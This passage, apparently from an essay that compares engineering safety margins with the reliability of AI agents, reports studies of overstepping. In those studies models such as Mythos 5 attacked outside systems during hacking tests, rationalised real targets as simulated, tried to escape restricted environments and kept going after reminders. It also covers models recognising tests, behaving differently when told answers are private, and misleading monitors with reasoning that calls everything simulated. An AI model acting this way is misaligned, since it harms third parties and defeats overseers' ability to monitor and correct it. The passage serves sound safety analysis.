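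The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have been mistaken about the stakes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulator with no internet connection. To the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, they added up to 16 notes that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. When asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said with about four notes that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

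Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which models broke into outside systems during tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One incident involved Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed each piece of output from that run in isolation to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated about 1% as evidence that the systems were real.

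Anthropic replayed a moment just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. When given stronger evidence that its target was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped that plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

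Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It usually recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Information about permission then had much more effect than information about reality:

| Model | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 16 notes about reality | Attack continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same notes and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |
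| Opus 4.7 | None | Some contact with the company's systems in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct ban from the operator | 0% |

The experiments test whether a learned policy becomes more careful by itself when the stakes rise. They don't test a penalty formula, because these models have no explicit λ. Mythos 5 could often say that the stakes were high without acting on it. Its errors were also biased. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. The calculation with *N* plans is too optimistic for such an agent because it assumes that the errors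 average zero before the search begins.

An agent can also lose track of a rule as it works. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

Newer models did better. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that they were being tested on whether they act as people intend. The improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated.

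Some models also tried to cross boundaries outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Hacking exercises are unusual, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour seen in them is unlikely in ordinary use.

An outside monitor can assess the stakes instead, but the agent's own account may mislead it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had described the harm it had done.

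### No record of comparable loads

Dutch engineers had about a century of water-level records to extrapolate from, but an agent may face combinations of tools, instructions and people that have never occurred. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where training examples are missing, a model's output depends entirely on the assumptions built into it, and that systems acting in the physical world have too many possible outcomes for the examples to cover.

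One advantage of software is that testers can run it far more often than they can load a bridge. If 30,000 independent tests produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 10,000. But choosing the conditions is difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six runs that had attacked outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. When an automated tester recreated a similar situation, with a task that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so that figure doesn't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. But the low rate in the records mostly reflects how rarely the dangerous combination arose. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that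 mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits.

Bridge engineers had a similar gap in their experience when wind made the Tacoma Narrows deck twist. They now test models of long, flexible decks in wind tunnels and shape the deck so that dangerous twisting would begin only at wind speeds the site is very unlikely to see. London's Millennium Bridge still surprised its designers in 2000. As the footbridge swayed sideways, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and this made it sway more. Engineers then tested it with groups of walkers under controlled conditions and installed dampers.

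Wind tunnels suggest a way to look for failures that past loads have not revealed. They are less useful as a model for testing agents, because nobody has a theory for scaling up results from a small simulation, and an agent, unlike a model bridge, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent passes all 30,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and they support an upper limit on its failure rate of only about 1 in 1,000.

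### A structure that training rebuilds

A steel rod can rust, but it isn't updated the way a learning agent is. Training can change how well an agent estimates risk, how much it values its task and how it responds to rules, so a safety margin fitted to one version may not suit the next. Suppose the designer sets a margin of three standard deviations of the error in the agent's risk estimates, and an update makes those errors 50% larger. The same margin is now only two standard deviations, and a slightly too risky plan passes about 17 times as often.

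Models can get better or worse as they change. Anthropic scored models from 1 (best) to 10 for reasoning that twisted the evidence or the rules to justify their actions. Opus 5's average improved from 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 at the end. Among finished models, the average worsened from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to about 4 for the later Mythos 5, then improved to about 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. When researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, it carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while the production version never did.

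Engineers who dig tunnels and deep foundations also work with material whose behaviour they learn as they go. Under the *observational method*, which Ralph Peck described in 1969, they design for the most probable soil conditions and prepare measures in case conditions are worse. They monitor ground movement during the work and carry out those measures if the movement passes a limit set in advance. This can justify a smaller initial margin, because engineers can add strength later.

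The method resembles testing each new version of an agent and withdrawing it if its harm rate passes a limit. The engineering method works only if the warning comes early enough for people to respond, so it doesn't suit soil that gives way suddenly. An agent can change within a single task. In the Mythos 5 run, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world impact fell from about 60% to 15% within 80 actions, long before the model published its malicious code.

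Measurement is also harder with learning agents, because a model's answers, unlike the movement of soil, can depend on who it is told will see them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question promised that the answer would stay private. People can also weaken the limits that measurements are checked against. Before an excavation beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed in 2004, killing four people, its walls had moved further than the limits allowed, and the contractor had raised the limits.

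### Copies that fail together

Two bridges built to the same drawings still differ in steel, soil and traffic, but copies of an agent can be identical, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target in four separate runs of the same test.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a delivery agent each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and almost never more than five. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, all 1,000 copies fail at once, on average once every three years or so. The expected number of failures is the same, but a city that can cope with one blocked street a day may not cope with 1,000. The years without failures would also give people a false sense of safety.

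Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from a shared cause *common-cause failure*, and they include it in their calculations. Suppose a chemical tank has two safety valves, each of which fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together on 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as the same bad maintenance, the figure is about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third valve with the same weakness only reduces it to about 10. Separating the valves or buying them from different makers reduces the risk more.

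The same calculation applies when an agent's work is checked by a copy of itself. Using a different model as the checker should help, but developers can't assume that its errors will be independent. Every model that Järviniemi and colleagues checked for invalid arguments produced some, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem in software in the 1980s. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have. Plant records can help estimate what share of valve failures have a common cause, but nobody has comparable records for agents.

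### When stopping does harm

Within reason, making a rod thicker makes it safer, so an engineer who is unsure knows which way to err. An agent often has no such safe direction. Several methods for cautious agents treat doing nothing as the safe default, but doing nothing is dangerous if the agent is supposed to call an ambulance or keep a pump running.

Suppose an agent controls a drainage pump and receives an instruction to shut it down for urgent repairs. If the instruction is forged and the agent obeys, flooding will cost $100,000. If it is genuine and the agent refuses, damage to the pump will cost $20,000. Refusing is cheaper on average only if the chance of forgery is above 1 in 6. A designer who wants extra caution about forgery might count the flood as ten times as costly, which lowers the threshold to about 1 in 50. If the chance of forgery is 1 in 20, the agent now refuses, at an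 expected cost of $19,000, compared with $5,000 for obeying. The extra margin against flooding has left the pump less protected.

Security engineers must choose whether an electric lock opens or stays locked when the power fails. A lock that opens lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators then recommended that two people always be in the cockpit.

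Designers of learning agents can borrow the habit of deciding which failure would be worse for each door. That is manageable for a building with 50 doors, but an agent meets situations that nobody has listed. It can hand doubtful cases to a person, as Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest, if it recognises them. They caution that the usual sign of doubt in a classifier, closeness to the boundary between two answers, is unreliable where the classifier has had few training examples, and they recommend that a person always examine rare combinations of inputs. When the system must decide within milliseconds, a person has no time to do this, so the system needs some reasonable way to stop by itself.

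An agent also has to be able to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into someone else's system. In a separate experiment on another incident, Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task every time when replayed from the point where its target had shut down, but in only 40% of replays from a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet it had reached was real.
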